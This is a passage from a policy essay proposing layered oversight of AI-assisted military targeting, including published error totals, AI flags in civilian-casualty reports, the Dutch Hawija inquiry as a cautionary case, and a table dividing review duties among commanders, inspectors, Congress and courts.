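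Outsiders know even less about the software. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the congressional hearing that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than governments, according to Military Times.

It is reasonable to keep the raw records secret, since an enemy could use the thresholds and known weaknesses in them to hide real launchers. But this doesn't justify hiding everything, because reviewers can get different degrees of access.

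Security-cleared inspectors can read the full records and publish a summary. Britain already does this for surveillance. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, has inspectors who examine secret files at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The commissioner publishes the number of errors each year without exposing the operations. These inspectors don't review air strikes, but inspectors of targeting records could work in a similar way. They would need a fixed term of office and a budget that the defence secretary can't cut.

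Closed reports to legislators are easier to arrange, and they can contain details such as which kinds of terrain cause errors. But members can't discuss them with outside experts, so a senator who reads that the software is "94 percent accurate" can't ask a statistician what that figure leaves out.

To let anyone check the method, a force could publish twice a year how many strikes involved an AI nomination, how many of those were reviewed, and how many errors of each kind the reviews found. If the totals showed that 6 percent of approved targets were wrong, an enemy still couldn't work out from that figure how to cause such an error. A force that carries out only a few strikes in a country can combine totals from several countries or periods so that they don't reveal any single operation.

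Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed at the hearing that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved in each incident. This would add little work, since the Pentagon already has to publish the report. If the report had included this information, outsiders would not have had to wait six years to learn of Maven's part in the Barisha strike.

The Pentagon should also publish how many of all its strikes involved AI, because flagging AI's involvement only in harmful strikes could still mislead. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strikes harmed civilians and that AI contributed to 7 of the 10. If AI contributed to 900 of the 1,000 strikes, the rate of harm was 0.8 percent with AI and 3 percent without it. If it contributed to only 500, the rates were 1.4 percent and 0.6 percent.

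Officials have already made public how many strikes Maven and Grok helped with, so they would be hard to believe if they objected that any such figure helps the enemy. If the military can publish such numbers to show that its software is useful, it can also publish them when something goes wrong.

### What happened in the Netherlands after Hawija

The Netherlands carried out the deadly 2015 bombing of the car bomb factory in Hawija. The public didn't learn this until 2019, which led to a national scandal and accusations of a cover-up, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

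An independent commission under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025. It criticised the ministry for informing parliament badly and the Dutch military for relying so heavily on American intelligence about the target. Weeks later, the ministry found footage of the damage, which it had thought was lost. The Dutch case shows that outside pressure can eventually produce a serious inquiry, but an inquiry that comes ten years late depends on which files can still be found.

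The same dependence could arise with AI. A Dutch pilot might attack a target that an American analyst nominated with Maven, while the decision record stays on an American server. The Dutch parliament would then question a minister who had never seen the evidence. Before an ally accepts such a nomination, it should secure the right to read the record behind it, before the strike and in any later inquiry.

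In 2023 the United States and the Netherlands founded an informal group of states that share ways to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reports that the United States planned not to send a delegation to the group's 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters. The Pentagon declined to comment, but a spokesperson had earlier said it "remains committed" to its responsibilities. The group could be a good place to agree on common rules for sharing decision records, but without the United States it would lack the country that supplies much of the software.

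### A proposed division of the work

The table below is a proposal, not a description of current practice. The last column lists sources that support part of the row, or "inferred" if the row follows only from the four tests.

| Reviewer | Records it should see | How often | What it may order | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting cell | Its own decision records | Every shift | Withdrawal of its own nominations | Kwik |
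| Commander and legal adviser | Error summaries, objections, suspected harmful strikes | Weekly | Restriction or suspension within the command | Kwik |
| Central technical team | Full records from all units, model versions | Constantly, with a random sample each month | Return to an earlier version, suspension everywhere | Kwik; Rao and colleagues |
| Test office | Exercise results, a sample of live records | Before each major update and once a year | A new test before wider use | GAO; Schiff's bill |
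| Civilian protection staff | Estimates of civilian harm, outcome data, harm reports | After every credible claim | A new assessment, a hold on targets that rely on a discredited source | DoD Office of Inspector General; Fadel and Bowman |
| Inspector general | Any record, and access to oversight meetings | Once a year and after serious failures | Release of documents, a written reply by a deadline | DoD Office of Inspector General |
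| Congress, with GAO's help | Closed reports, error rates, contract terms | Every six months | Testimony, documents, conditions on funding | Schiff's bill; Hathaway and colleagues |
| Courts | Records that bear on a case | When someone brings a case | Disclosure, and remedies where the law allows | Inferred |
| Supplier | Fault reports without sensitive details | Whenever a fault appears | Nothing, but it proposes repairs | Inferred |
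| Outside investigators | Published totals, the AI flag, short accounts of harmful strikes | Twice a year | Nothing, but they can submit evidence and get an answer | Military Times (Klasing); Shabibi |

Ten reviewers need not paralyse a headquarters at war, because most of them would read samples and totals that software can compile from the logs, and several would act only after something had gone wrong. The targeting cell would have little to do beyond reporting its errors and answering occasional questions. The main expense would be the staff who find out what targets really were, and the cuts of 2025 removed many of the people who could have done that.

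Reviewers will sometimes disagree, as when a commander in heavy fighting wants to keep using software that the technical team considers unsafe. Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it, so either the commander or the technical team should be able to suspend it in that command, but both should have to agree to lift the suspension. If they can't agree, a senior officer outside the command should decide in writing within a day, and the inspector general should receive a copy.
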